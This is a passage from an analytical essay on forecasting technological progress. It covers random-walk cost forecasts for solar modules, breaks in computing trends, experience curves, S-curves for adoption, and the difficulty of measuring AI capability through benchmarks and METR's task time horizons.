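[−1.26 + 2.62 × 25.8] / 1.40 ≈ 47.4

standard deviation = 0.15 × √47.4 ≈ 1.03

A standard deviation of 1.03 in logarithms is a factor of 2.8. The forecast therefore gives about a two-in-three chance of a price between 5 and 42 cents, and a 95 per cent chance of one between 2 cents and $1.13. These ranges are wide partly because solar prices moved far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimated volatility.

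For the price in 2030 to exceed its 2013 level, log cost would have to end up 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, above the median forecast, which has a probability of about 5 per cent. With uncorrelated shocks, the standard deviation would be 0.76 and the probability about 1 per cent. If we also ignored uncertainty in the improvement rate, the probability would be 0.3 per cent. The median is the same in all three cases, so reporting only the median hides the assumptions that matter most for the risk.

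On these figures, the average of the possible prices is about 26 cents. This is higher than the median of 15 cents because prices can rise further above the median than they can fall below it.

The same method gives the chance that one technology will overtake another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar that costs a third as much in 2013 and shows no trend. Solar's median forecast falls below the rival's after ln 3 / 0.10, or about 11 years. The uncertainty in the cost gap depends on both technologies, so solar is far from certain to be cheaper by then. If the rival is as volatile as solar, solar has only about a two in three chance of being cheaper after 17 years.

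That calculation assumes that the two technologies' shocks are independent. Shocks that hit both equally leave the gap between them unchanged, so a positive correlation makes the gap easier to forecast. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that solar is cheaper rises to 72 per cent. The gap between two AI domains would also be easier to forecast if their shocks were positively correlated.

### How the solar forecast has fared

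Thirteen years on, solar modules in most of the world are much cheaper than the median forecast. That forecast for 2026 was 22 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, or about 31 cents in today's money after roughly 40 per cent US inflation. *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026) gives a benchmark export price of 10.9 cents a watt at the end of July 2026 for modules with TOPCon cells, now the dominant type. InfoLink (2026) reports an average of 11.5 cents outside China that month.

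European prices were also below the median. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports record lows in 2025, with high-efficiency modules at $0.15 and bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides, at $0.27. The United States is the exception. S&P Global (2026) found prices there about three times as high as in Europe or China, and *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026) reports a further rise by December.

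The table shows these prices in 2013 dollars alongside Farmer and Lafond's forecasts for the same years. The last column gives the probability that their forecast assigned to a price that low or lower.

| Market | Price per watt | In 2013 dollars, roughly | Forecast probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exports, July 2026 | $0.109 | $0.08 | 11% |
| Europe, high-efficiency, 2025 | $0.15 | $0.11 | 16% |
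| Europe, bifacial, 2025 | $0.27 | $0.20 | 39% |
| United States, December 2026 | over $0.40 | over $0.29 | over 61% |

Most buyers paid less than the median forecast, but all four prices are well inside the 95 per cent range. The improvement rate since 2013, measured by Chinese export prices, has been about 0.18 a year instead of 0.10.

Chinese export modules cost about $0.084 in February 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global module prices stable-to-soft amid mixed sentiments* (2025). The forecast, which allowed for correlated shocks, had given a price that low a probability of 4 or 5 per cent. If it had assumed uncorrelated shocks, the probability would have been about 1 per cent, and the price would have fallen outside the 95 per cent range. This outcome is weak evidence for the method compared with the hindcasts, because it covers only one technology and prices in successive years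 are not independent tests.

Also, no single price series runs from Farmer and Lafond's data to the present. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources, including Farmer and Lafond's figures for 2004 to 2009 and European benchmark prices from 2010. The choice of market can move the result from the 11th percentile to above the median, as the table shows.

Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy, without error estimates, and projected that it would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. That year is now weeks away, and solar's share is still far below 20 per cent. They had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

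Module prices have since risen from their low. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) put the Chinese export price at $0.115 on 20 January, and pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026) linked the rise to China's decision to end a 9 per cent export tax rebate. Most of the increase remained six months later. A forecaster using the random walk would start from the new price, whereas one using a fitted line would expect prices to return to the line.

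The two approaches now give very different forecasts for 2030. Starting from $0.109 and keeping the old rate and volatility, the random walk gives a median of about 7 cents in today's money and a 95 per cent range of 3 to 16 cents. Farmer and Lafond's 2013 median forecast is about 21 cents in today's money, which is above that range, so a return to their original path would now be a surprise.

But the random walk uses only past prices and does not account for why they fell. Dardour and colleagues report that oversupply and competition had pushed Chinese manufacturers to sell modules close to or even below the cost of making them. Some of the recent price fall therefore came out of profits, and manufacturers cannot sell at a loss indefinitely. This is a reason to put more weight on higher prices in 2030 than the random walk does.

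## How steady is a technology's improvement rate?

Improvement rates are steady enough that old data usually help a forecast. Farmer and Lafond tested this by varying how many past yearly changes they used to estimate each rate. Using more years averages out more noise, so it should reduce errors if rates are constant. But if rates change quickly, the oldest data reflect a rate that no longer holds, and using fewer years should work better.

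Farmer and Lafond ran their hindcasts with windows of 4 to 16 yearly changes. Errors shrank as the window grew at the forecast spans they checked, from one to fifteen years, and by about as much as they would if each technology improved at a constant rate. The longest window gave the best forecasts, and they thought an even longer one might do better with longer records.

Some of this improvement comes from better estimates of volatility rather than of the rates, because Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated volatility. In their simple model, lengthening the window from 4 changes to 16 cuts the mean squared scaled error of a five-year forecast by a factor of 4.5. Better estimates of volatility account for a factor of 2.6, and better estimates of the rate for a factor of 1.7.

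The results for long windows also come from few technologies. Judging by the record lengths in Farmer and Lafond's table, only 20 of the 53 technologies have enough data for even a one-year forecast from 16 changes, and only six have enough for a fifteen-year forecast. They got similar results with windows of up to 35 changes, but only five technologies had enough data for the longest window.

### What the window test can miss

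A long window can estimate the current rate more accurately than a short one even after the rate has changed. Suppose a technology with the volatility of solar modules, 0.15, improved at 0.10 a year for ten years and then at 0.04 for five. The last five changes give an unbiased estimate of the new rate, with a standard error of 0.067. All fifteen changes give an estimate that is too high by 0.04 on average, but its standard error is 0.039. The typical error, counting both bias and noise, is 0.056 for the long window and 0.067 for the short one. If the volatility were 0.05, the short window would be much more accurate.

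Rates could also wander gradually. If the rate moves each year by a random amount with standard deviation s, the variance of its estimate from m changes is roughly

K²/m + s²m/3

where K is the volatility. The first term is noise, which shrinks with a longer window, and the second comes from outdated data. The best window is about 1.7 · K/s. With a volatility of 0.15, it is 16 changes when s is 0.016. Over ten years, a rate that wanders by this much could easily go from 0.10 to 0.05 or 0.15. Yet it would raise the mean squared error of fifteen-year forecasts made from five changes by only about 30 per cent, which would be hard to detect in so few long records.

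Farmer and Lafond say that their series are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified. They also report several clear structural breaks (lasting changes in the improvement rate) in their data, but conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. The window test supports that conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence that rates are constant.

### Computing accelerated over the long run

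The largest known break in a technology's improvement rate is in computing. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices by how many standard computations they could perform per second and found "a major break in the trend around World War II". Performance has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the standard used.

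In the century before the Second World War, computing power grew by perhaps a factor of ten, or about 2.3 per cent a year. From 1940 to 2001 it grew by an average of 55 per cent a year. Someone in 1940 who extended the old rate to 2001 would have expected a fourfold improvement, but the actual factor was about 400 billion. Nordhaus measured early machines by how fast they added and later ones by broader tests. He changed measures at about the time growth sped up, so the exact date and size of the acceleration are uncertain, but the change of measure could hardly explain a difference this large.

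In their 2011 study, Nagy and colleagues examined six measures of information technology: storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each with and without cost. Five of the six records began in the nineteenth century. They fitted a curve that includes steady exponential growth as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, and α, β and λ are constants. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, growth is faster than exponential, and the doubling time falls by the same amount every year. For example, if λ is −0.1 and performance now doubles every seven years, the doubling time falls by about 0.07 years each year and reaches zero in about a century. λ was negative and statistically significant for all six measures.

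Performance cannot become infinite, so an accelerating curve that reaches infinity must break down eventually. The estimated dates at which the curves reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and colleagues also fitted two exponentials joined at a break, which scored better than the accelerating curve on five of the six measures after a penalty for extra parameters. The differences were too small to show which was right. They doubted the broken exponential would forecast well, because a trend that has changed once may change again.

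The choice between the two curves matters a lot for a long forecast, since one predicts further acceleration and the other a constant rate. It matters less over shorter periods. With the λ of −0.1 above, the improvement rate rises only from 0.10 to 0.12 in twenty years, and ordinary volatility could hide that change. Farmer and Lafond suggest that the generalised Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of about 50 years or less.

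Acceleration may not be unique to computing. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports a faster-than-exponential trend in small arms, from bows to modern firearms, over about 800 years. But the study used the historical data to choose how its performance measure combined the weapons' attributes, which makes a regular trend less surprising. The projectiles' kinetic energy, taken alone, followed no such trend.

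### Slowdowns and reversals

Improvement in computing has since slowed, at least on some measures. Until about 2004, chipmakers could fit more transistors into the same area without using more power, an effect called Dennard scaling. When it ended, heat and power limits stopped clock speeds from rising, and manufacturers turned to chips with several processing cores.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. Processors' speed on a single task began to improve more slowly around 2005. The number of tasks they could complete in a given time kept improving at about the old rate until around 2015, because extra cores help with many tasks at once. The decline in the cost of computation also didn't slow until the mid-2010s. A forecaster could therefore date the slowdown to around 2005 or around 2015, depending on whether the computer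 was used for single tasks or for many at once.

These dates are approximate, because Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the possible turning points before fitting their lines. They also found that graphics chips and cloud computing had kept the cost of computation falling rapidly, and thought that progress might speed up again.

The construction costs of coal-fired power stations fell for about seventy years, then began to rise. Farmer and Lafond date the reversal to around 1980, while McNerney, Farmer and Trancik date it to around 1970. Even a very long record of decline would not have protected a forecaster against this reversal.

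### Steps and waits

A technology's improvement can also look unsteady because it comes in steps. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) followed 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers, computer memory and car batteries. They recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year and counted any improvement as a step.

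Their model estimates the size of a technology's next step and the wait before it. Both estimates combine the technology's own history with that of the others, and can also account for factors such as the number of competing technologies. The median step across the 25 technologies is an improvement of about 68 per cent, and the median wait is 4.5 years. Magnetic storage improved by an average of about 42 per cent every 15 months, while incandescent lamps improved by about 12 per cent every twenty years.

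Some of this pattern comes from the method. A record of the best product on sale stays flat until someone launches a better one, even if engineers make progress every month. Sood and colleagues also left out cost, which can fall between launches.

They then tried to forecast each technology's last five years, 2005 to 2009 in most cases. Without the additional factors, assuming no change gave a median error of 0.24 in logarithms, compared with 0.45 for an exponential trend. One would expect this when a typical wait lasts almost as long as the forecast period. With those factors included, the step model had a median error of 0.13 and the exponential 0.30.

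But the *mean* errors, calculated from their results for each technology, are almost identical: 0.41 for the step model and 0.42 for the exponential. The step model's error was zero for five technologies, but about 1.4, or a factor of four, for laser printers and LED lighting. It did well when performance changed little, but on average it was no better than the exponential model at anticipating big improvements. Steps therefore describe many product records well, but they help less with forecasting than the median errors suggest.

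### A survey of sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a group that studies the prospects for advanced AI, looked for much larger jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the invention arrived 95 years early. They called jumps of at least ten years "substantial" and jumps of at least 100 years "large". They called a jump "robust" if, in their judgement, it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

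| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (10 years or more) | 88 | 20 |
| Large (100 years or more) | 39 | 15 |
| Substantial and robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps. The events include the development of nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message. On average, large robust jumps supplied 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

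AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these frequencies as a loose upper bound. The counting rule also makes jumps easier to find in slow trends. If performance suddenly rises by half, that is about 40 years of progress for a technology improving at 0.01 a year, but less than one year for one improving at 0.50. The faster technology would have to improve almost 150-fold at once to gain ten years of progress.

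How steady progress looks also depends on what is measured. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports an average of 4.6 substantial jumps per trend for product features, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 for everything else. A single customer can decide to build a giant ship, whether or not it is useful. The *Great Eastern*, built in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size and lost money for years. Measures closer to a technology's main purpose jumped less often, so they are a better comparison for most forecasts.

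Some jumps occur when one steadily improving technology overtakes another. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, but they could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. By the first non-stop crossing, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the record for crossing speed jumped even though aircraft had been improving for years.

When a new technology replaces an old one, the improvement rate of the whole field can change. Suppose an old technology improves at 0.05 a year, and a new one starts with a twentieth of its performance but improves at 0.30. The new technology takes the lead after twelve years, and the rate for the best available technology rises sixfold, even though neither technology's own rate has changed. In Nordhaus's account, computing passed through seven successive technologies, from manual calculation to microprocessors, so replacement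 may explain part of its acceleration. A forecaster who tracks new technologies as well as the leading one has some chance of anticipating such a change.

A jump may also be a sign of faster progress. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. After a jump in the late 1980s, for instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. She presents the link as a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions. The Egyptian pyramids were a jump in building height, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

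### Steady averages from uneven progress

A technology can improve unevenly from year to year and still have a steady long-run rate. If a technology had the median step and the median wait between steps in Sood and colleagues' data, and its steps arrived at random, its long-run rate would be the step divided by the wait, or 0.52/4.5 ≈ 0.12 a year in logarithms. In any five years, it would have about a one in three chance of not improving at all. Over 45 years it would take ten steps on average, give or take about three, so its measured rate would usually be between 0.08 and 0.15.

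Singh and colleagues note that a short stretch of a noisy exponential can look as if it is levelling off, and they cite a 1995 study of chipmaking equipment in which the flattening did not last. Jumps do not necessarily invalidate the random walk model. When Farmer and Lafond simulated yearly shocks with more extreme values, forecast errors grew mainly over short spans, because many shocks add together over longer ones. They found little sign of such extremes in the real forecast errors.

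Lasting changes in the rate do not average out over longer periods. No one has counted them in a random sample of technologies, but the long records allow a rough guess at how often they happen. The cost and speed of computing had two major breaks in about 170 years, one around 1940 and one around 2015. Coal plant costs had two in about a century, one when they began to rise and one when they levelled off. That is one break every 50 to 85 years, which would mean about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a break in any ten years and 20 to 35 per cent in any twenty.

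These figures are probably too high for a typical technology, since computing and coal plants attract attention partly because their trends changed. But many smaller breaks must go unnoticed in short, noisy records.

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts already reflect ordinary breaks, so someone who uses their error ranges for a similar technology should not widen the ranges for those breaks. The ranges allow much less for a reversal like that of coal plants, and hardly at all for a change as large as computing's in the 1940s.

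## Do production data, S-curves or experts forecast better?

Production data predict costs only slightly better than calendar time does, even when the forecaster knows future production. Experts did worse than simple trend models in a comparison of forecasts for energy technologies. S-curves can forecast how widely people will use a technology, which is different from how good it will become.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

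Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws on their 62 technologies. Each law explains the logarithm of unit cost by something different.

| Law | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

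Goddard's law attributes falling costs to economies of scale. A factory that makes a million units a year can make each one more cheaply than a factory that makes a thousand, regardless of how much experience either has.

The researchers ran hindcasts from every possible starting year, fitting each law to all the earlier data. The production-based laws used the actual production figures for the years being forecast. Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it. The other five laws produced 37,745 forecast errors.

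To compare the five laws, Nagy and colleagues took the square root of each forecast's logarithmic error (in base 10). This square root grew roughly in a straight line with the forecast span. For all five laws, the line started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. With a starting value of 0.17, a typical ten-year forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5 on the lowest slope and 1.6 on the highest. After twenty years, the factors are 2.6 and 3.4.

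Wright's law gave the best forecasts overall, and Moore's law was close behind. The difference in how fast their errors grew was borderline statistically significant. Goddard's law did only slightly worse over short spans, so economies of scale probably account for a good part of the predictability. Differences in forecast accuracy between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws.

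### Why production adds so little

Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws would be hard to tell apart. Suppose that cumulative production x grows exponentially at a rate g, while cost y changes exponentially with drift μ. With A and C as constants:

x = A · exp(gt), so t = ln(x/A) / g

y = C · exp(μt) = C · (x/A)^(μ/g)

The second line is Wright's law, with an exponent w equal to the improvement rate divided by g. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost all 62 records, and the exponents Nagy and colleagues measured directly were close to those this formula gives.

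Sahal's result also means that a technology's cost can fall steeply with each doubling of cumulative production without falling quickly over time. In the data used in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the cost of geothermal electricity fell by 47 per cent per doubling, and that of wind turbines by only 5 per cent. Their yearly improvement rates were still similar, at 0.049 and 0.038, because cumulative production of wind turbines grew about seven times as fast.

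The same algebra explains the trouble with Nordhaus's law. If cost falls by 0.10 a year while cumulative production grows by 0.20, three very different versions of the law fit the past equally well:

- time lowers log cost by 0.10 a year, and production has no effect;
- time has no effect, and production has a coefficient of −0.5;
- time *raises* log cost by 0.30 a year, and production has a coefficient of −2.

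If production growth then drops to 0.15, these versions forecast yearly falls of 0.10, 0.075 and zero. A little noise in the data can determine which version a forecaster ends up with.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the contest on 51 products, with the random-walk method from Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. In its version of Wright's law, each year's change in log cost is proportional to the change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. Even with future production known, Wright's law was only slightly better, mainly at the longest spans, where there were few forecasts. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. (A 2008 test by Alberth had found experience curves vastly superior.)

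One reason is that cumulative production is very smooth. If annual production grows at 0.10 a year with a volatility of 0.10, cumulative production has a volatility of only about 0.02, because each year adds a small amount to a large total. Write g_past and g_future for the average growth of cumulative production before and after the forecast date, and s for the volatility of its past growth. With m past changes and a span of τ years, the variance of a Wright's law forecast is

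error variance = σ² · [τ + (τ²/m) · g_future² / (g_past² + s²)]

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. When production grows at a constant rate, the last fraction equals one and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. Uneven growth in the past makes the forecast *more* accurate, because it shows how cost responds to production. But to halve the part of the variance due to error in the estimated rate, the past swings must be as large as the average growth itself. Among the 51 products, only primary magnesium had swings that large over its full record. Faster growth in future has the opposite effect. If steady growth doubles, that part of the variance quadruples.

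Unlike a hindcast, a forecast using Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship* uses the law to project that the cost of sending a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. Its central scenario assumes that payload sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year, the average since 2010. Because an error in the launch forecast would cause an error in the cost forecast, the paper also tries growth rates based on the past 10 and 30 years.

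### Production in wartime

Peacetime records leave cause and effect unclear, because greater production may lower costs but lower costs also increase sales. Nordhaus's 2014 model shows how far this can distort estimates of production's effect on costs. Suppose costs fall by about 5 per cent a year regardless of production, and by a further 13 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. Demand grows by about 10 per cent a year, and by another 1 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price. An ordinary experience curve would then show costs falling by 28 per cent per doubling, more than twice the true effect of production.

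Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tried to solve this problem by studying American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the battlefield, largely regardless of price. Production also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so it did not simply increase over time. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, while the labour needed for each car kept falling.

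The researchers used three datasets to estimate how much of the monthly change in cost was associated with cumulative production and how much with a constant trend over time.

| Data | Coverage | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Share of decline due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 products, at two dates each | 4% | 60% |
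| Contract prices | 7 of 10 military price indices | 7% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the two influences as important "in roughly similar proportions". If each accounts for half, and costs are falling by 0.10 a year, doubling the growth rate of production would raise the rate of decline to 0.15. Moore's law would still predict 0.10, while Wright's law would predict 0.20.

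The even split is an average over very different products. For contract prices, the effect of production was not statistically significant once the model included a time trend, and it disappeared when each category had its own trend. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures for research spending, which grew very fast during the war and could have contributed to either production's share or the time trend's. Their estimates depend on their assumptions about how much of each product factories had made before the war, though the time trend's share stayed below about 70 per cent under plausible assumptions. They cite Funk and Magee, who found significant progress before technologies went on sale, which production experience can hardly explain.

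### Experts against models

Experts can use information that is not yet in any price record, such as a promising design or a coming policy change. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested whether this helps by comparing expert elicitations, in which specialists give ranges for future costs, with four models based on either Moore's law or Wright's law. They scored forecasts made in various past years, at most ten years ahead, against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies.

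The models did better than the experts: their ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often. CMCC's summary, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, reports that the models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both approaches were too pessimistic, with median forecasts higher than the actual cost for five of the six.

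The six tests are not independent. Meng and colleagues think policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, so the shared error may be closer to one surprise than to five. They also caution against concluding that models usually beat experts. The evidence of expert overconfidence is clearer, because the experts' ranges for 2030 are again generally narrower than the models'.

Wind specialists made a similar mistake. In 2020 they expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what a 2015 survey had predicted. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* suggests that competitive auctions, rapid growth in turbine size and low interest rates helped cause the unexpected fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that large models of energy and the economy have also tended to overestimate the costs of renewables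 and underestimate how much people would build. Under Wright's law, underestimating how much people would build would contribute to overestimating costs.

Experts may be more useful when they answer questions closer to their own knowledge. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much customisation they needed. The researchers then used data on other technologies to convert those ratings into likely rates of cost decline. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100 per cent with actual costs. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the histories of all three technologies were well known.

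### Forecasting adoption with S-curves

An S-curve describes how a technology spreads. Adoption is slow at first, then rapid, and levels off as the market fills. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

x(t) = L / [1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))]

Here x is the amount in use, L the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Early growth is almost exponential, so a high ceiling reached late looks just like a low ceiling reached soon. When adoption is at 5 per cent of the ceiling, the curve is only 5 per cent below the exponential it started on, and one unusual year can hide a gap that small.

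Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, found a way to forecast a technology's adoption from an early stage. They collected data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their adoption curves had remarkably similar shapes. Forecasters can use this shared shape to fill in some of the information missing from a young technology's own record. In tests on past data, forecasts starting from 5 per cent adoption were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead.

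Forecasts with a typical error of a factor of two can still miss by much more. The forecast for solar energy in 2050 has a median of about 85 petawatt-hours a year and a 90 per cent range of 18 to 290. Wagenvoort's (2026) doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, which contains an earlier version of the work, gives a range of 13 to 470. The thesis also shows that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, and can do so even when the data cover 30 per cent of the curve.

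The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Wagenvoort kept only technologies with a complete S-curve and removed data from their later decline, so the results cannot show how often a technology that seems to be taking off fails to spread. A forecaster also cannot be sure that a new technology is at 5 per cent of its ceiling, because no one knows the ceiling yet.

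In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) warns that curves fitted in a technology's formative years are especially likely to produce overconfident forecasts. He also warns against treating total stock, yearly additions and market share as interchangeable. On a logistic curve, for example, yearly additions start to fall when the total reaches half its final level. Tankwa regards S-curves as regularities in the data, not laws or causes. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) question whether wind and solar follow a simple S-curve, and propose the peak growth of leading countries as an upper bound on global expansion.

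All of this concerns adoption rather than performance. Mobile phones can keep getting faster after nearly everyone owns one, and sales of a product can grow long after it has stopped improving. Adoption must level off once there are no more customers to reach, but we can't infer from that when cost or performance will stop improving.

### Choosing a variable for AI

These results strengthen the case for calendar time as the starting point for forecasting AI capabilities. But a forecast based on time predicts the same progress whether investment doubles or stops.

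For AI forecasts, computing power is a natural substitute for production as a predictor. But if computing power has grown at a steady exponential rate, Sahal's algebra applies, and a close fit between computing power and capability is not evidence that computing power will forecast better than time alone. Better algorithms developed over the same years could produce the same fit. Capability may also drive computing power, since more capable models attract money for more of it, as well as the other way around.

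A forecaster would also have to decide which computing power to count. The amount used to train one model is more like Goddard's annual production, while the total used for all past training and experiments is closer to Wright's cumulative production. *The structure of technological learning* found that such choices materially changed cost forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Even with the same learning rate, the forecasts varied across reasonable assumptions about whose experience to count.

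Growth in computing power depends partly on spending. Its logarithmic growth rate is the sum of the rates for spending and for computing power per dollar. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.3 a year, and spending then stops growing. Growth in computing power falls from 0.8 to 0.3. A forecast based only on time would show no slowdown, while one based only on computing power would show progress continuing at 38 per cent of its old rate. If time accounted for 33 to 60 per cent of progress, as in the wartime data, progress would continue at 58 to 75 per cent of its old rate. Those shares come from aircraft and munitions, and the share for AI could be quite different.

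S-curves are better suited to forecasting how many people or companies will use AI than what it will be able to do. Experts might help most with forecasting the inputs, for instance by judging whether spending can keep growing. Any forecast based on spending or computing power also needs a range for that input, because the hindcasts that used actual production figures left out the error that comes from having to predict them.

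## Can AI capability be measured well enough to draw such curves?

Researchers can measure AI capability well enough to plot it over time and estimate a trend. But most of their scales lack a unit as well defined as dollars per watt, so the rates of improvement often can't be compared with those for solar modules or transistors.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI measures can show that one model is better than another but can't reliably show by how much, because the apparent size of the gap depends on the scale. Prices in dollars per watt can be compared as ratios: halving the price doubles the watts a budget buys, in 1960 as in 2010. Temperatures in degrees Celsius can't be compared as ratios, since 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, but their differences are still meaningful, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise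 as going from 20 to 30.

### Percentage scores

The improvement rate on a benchmark can depend on whether we count right or wrong answers, and the scores provide no basis for choosing between them. Suppose the best score rises from 90 to 99 per cent in a year. The improvement rate is 0.10 if we count right answers, the same as for solar modules. It is 2.3 if we count wrong answers, which fall from 10 to 1 per cent, and that is far above the rate for DNA sequencing.

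Benchmark scores also have a maximum. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Few stay informative for the ten years that Nagy and colleagues required of each technology's record. The usable range can also be narrower than 0 to 100 per cent, because guessing earns 25 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test and faulty questions can keep even an excellent model below 100.

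An analyst who joins the records of an older test and its harder replacement could find an acceleration or a steady trend, depending on the scale used for the scores. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of six models on *MMLU*, a broad multiple-choice test, and on its harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. Differences between models were about 1.3 times as large on *MMLU-Pro* in percentage points, twice as large in logarithms of the score, and about the same size in log-odds (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones).

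### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, avoids the 100 per cent ceiling by expressing capability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

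p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p, as METR (2026) shows:

horizon at success rate p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that 80 per cent horizons were about a fifth as long as 50 per cent horizons. That implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks. The formula also gives it a 99 per cent horizon of 17 seconds, but this is an extrapolation. One of the method's developers, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

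The 50 per cent success rate that defines a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How far to trust the hours

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which would take almost two years at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days.

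The intervals widened because estimating h requires failures as well as successes. If a model solved every task in the suite, any sufficiently large h would fit. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made an upper limit hard to establish, as Understanding AI explains. Long tasks are also scarce, and Cotra notes that estimates of how long they take humans are more often guesses. In February, METR (2026) described its newly enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

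That warning concerned the suite then in use. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also found that those capabilities were getting harder to measure. The update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

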